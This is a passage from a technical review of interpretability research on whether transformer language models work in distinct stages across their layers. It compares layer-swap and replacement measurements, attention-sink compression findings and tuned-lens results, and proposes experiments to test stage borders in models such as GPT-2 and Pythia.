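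Of these explanations, gradual borders and a weak test seem the most likely, and both may apply. Swapping longer runs of layers on either side of a suspected border would be a stronger test, because the later stage's layers would run with less of the earlier stage's work done. These swaps would have to be compared with swaps of the same length elsewhere in the model, since longer swaps generally do more damage in ordinary models wherever they are.

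### Garcia's groups of layers

Garcia's replacement distances provide the nearest published candidates for interior borders. In GPT-2 XL, 42 of the 47 neighbouring pairs have replacement distances below 0.10 nats, and the lowest is 0.020, for layers 2 and 3. At layer 13, the distance jumps to 0.832 nats. Garcia describes this jump as a border between two clusters of similar layers.

The peak may instead come from one unusual layer. If layer 13 did something that no other layer does, replacement would do a lot of damage in both pairs that include it, even if the layers on either side all belonged to one stage. Replacing layer 12 with layer 14, and layer 14 with layer 12, would help to distinguish the two cases. This should do little damage if layer 13 is an exception, and much more if the stage changes there.

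The location also fits the four stages poorly. Layer 13 is a little over a quarter of the way up the stack, but the border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling should be near layer 24.

In the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers and identified three groups: layers 0–2, 3–12 and 13–23. Most pairs within layers 3–12 have distances below 0.10 nats. Garcia suggests that the early layers process tokens and positions, the middle layers repeat a general refinement, and the late layers prepare the output.

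These groups resemble stages, but their borders are weak. Layers 2 and 3 straddle the lower border and layers 12 and 13 straddle the upper one, yet both pairs have replacement distances below 0.10 nats. Layers 12 and 14 are also on opposite sides of the upper border, and Garcia puts their distance below 0.05 nats. Nor are the layers in the first group all similar, since every pair involving layer 0 has a distance above 2.0 nats. The three groups therefore describe a broad pattern across distant pairs, which a curve of neighbouring pairs would mostly not show.

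A clear replacement peak may not appear in the swap curve, because two layers with very different functions can run in either order, like the separate pair in the earlier example.

In Garcia's measurements, the damage curves for swapping and replacement reach their lowest points at very different depths. Among neighbouring pairs, replacement does the least damage for layers 9 and 10 in Pythia-1.4B and for layers 11 and 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. The least damaging swap is 10 layers higher in Pythia and 14 layers higher in Llama. The highest points could also differ in depth.

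Garcia reports that replacement and swapping give broadly similar results in GPT-2, so swapping could produce a peak at layer 13 of GPT-2 XL. But Garcia gives no swap distance for that layer, and Lad and colleagues, who swapped every neighbouring pair in the same model, report no such peak.

### Mixing, compressing and refining

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) divide the layers differently in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They propose three phases: broad mixing of information between tokens in the first 20% of the layers, compressed processing from 20% to 85%, and refinement in the last 15%.

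Their early border comes from sudden growth in the vector of the first token, which is usually a special marker for the start of the text. This growth occurs in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In six models they examined closely, the vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. Many attention heads then direct much of their attention to this token, which carries little information, so they move much less information between the other tokens.

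To measure compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the vectors of all the tokens in a text into one matrix and calculate how the total squared length is divided among perpendicular directions. If *p*ⱼ is the share in direction *j*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ.

The entropy is low when a few directions dominate. They prove that a single enormous vector is enough to cause this. If the first token's squared length is *c* times the total for all the other tokens, the largest share is at least

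(c + α) / (c + 1),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. With *c* = 99 and α = 0, at least 99% of the total lies in one direction.

An intervention in Llama 3 8B supports this account. Removing the first MLP's update to the first token kept the entropy score at 0.4–0.5, when it otherwise fell to 0.02, and attention no longer concentrated on that token. But the result also suggests that the word "compression" applies only in a limited sense. Because the matrix includes the first token, the matrix's entropy can collapse even if the vectors of the other tokens remain as varied as before.

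The early border, where the mixing phase ends, comes after the first layer in some models and about 20% of the way through the layers in others. Within a single model, the border is sharp and comes at the same layer whatever the text, which is layer 5 in Pythia-410M.

### Guessing and refining

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual change from rough guesses to refined predictions. They decoded the residual stream at every depth with the tuned lens, which resembles the logit lens but first applies a trained correction to each layer's output. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% at the end. About 80% of those early guesses changed before the final layer.

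The correction could itself favour common tokens, so Gupta and colleagues trained versions of the lens with up to 1,000 times fewer updates on the most common token. That token still dominated the early predictions.

On multiple-choice questions, the models behaved more as if they had two stages. They moved the valid answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of the ranking within about the first half of the layers, and chose between them in the rest. Gupta and colleagues tested this by copying the stream from a question about sentiment into the same layer of a model that was answering an exam question. The model still answered with one of the letters when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a later one.

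The result supports a change of phase, although some switch would occur in any model because a later copy leaves fewer layers in which to recover the right kind of answer. The stronger evidence is that the switch happened close to the depth indicated by the tuned lens.

The depth at which a prediction emerged varied greatly between tokens. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" first reached the top of the ranking around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact whose answer was three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Because of this variation, averaging across tokens probably blurs the borders in a damage curve.

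### Do the accounts agree?

| Account | Early border | Middle border | Late border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | After the first few layers | About 50% | 85–90% |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | After the first layer to about 20% | None | About 85% |
| Gupta and colleagues | None | By about 50% on multiple-choice questions | None |
| Csordás and colleagues | None | About 50% | None |

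The late borders agree fairly well, since 85% and 90% of depth are only about one layer apart in a 24-layer model. The main disagreement is over the midpoint, which lies well inside the compressed phase. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that performance on text-generation tasks improves mostly in the second half of that phase, after about 52% of depth. The models may therefore start forming predictions near the midpoint without any sudden change in the measures that define compression.

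The accounts conflict more directly over attention. Lad and colleagues find that attention is most local in the early layers and becomes less local with depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe early attention as diffuse and late attention as local. Different measures could explain the disagreement about early layers, because attention spread evenly over the nearest 16 tokens is both local and fairly diffuse, but they don't explain the disagreement about late layers as easily.

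The sudden growth of the first token's vector is probably the best border to test with swaps, because it is sharp and its position is known in advance. In Pythia-410M, it comes at layer 5, where Garcia found that the largest magnification of a small input change averages 5.1, compared with 1.9 at layer 4 and 1.5 at layer 6. The match may be a coincidence, since layer 3 has a similar spike of 4.6. Garcia's pair-by-pair profile for this model gives only the gap between replacement and swap damage, so we can't tell from it whether swaps around layer 5 do more damage than swaps at nearby layers.

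The growth of this vector appears around step 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. If this growth creates a border that swapping layers can reveal, the damage curve should have no peak near layer 5 at the earliest checkpoints and should develop one at about step 1,000.
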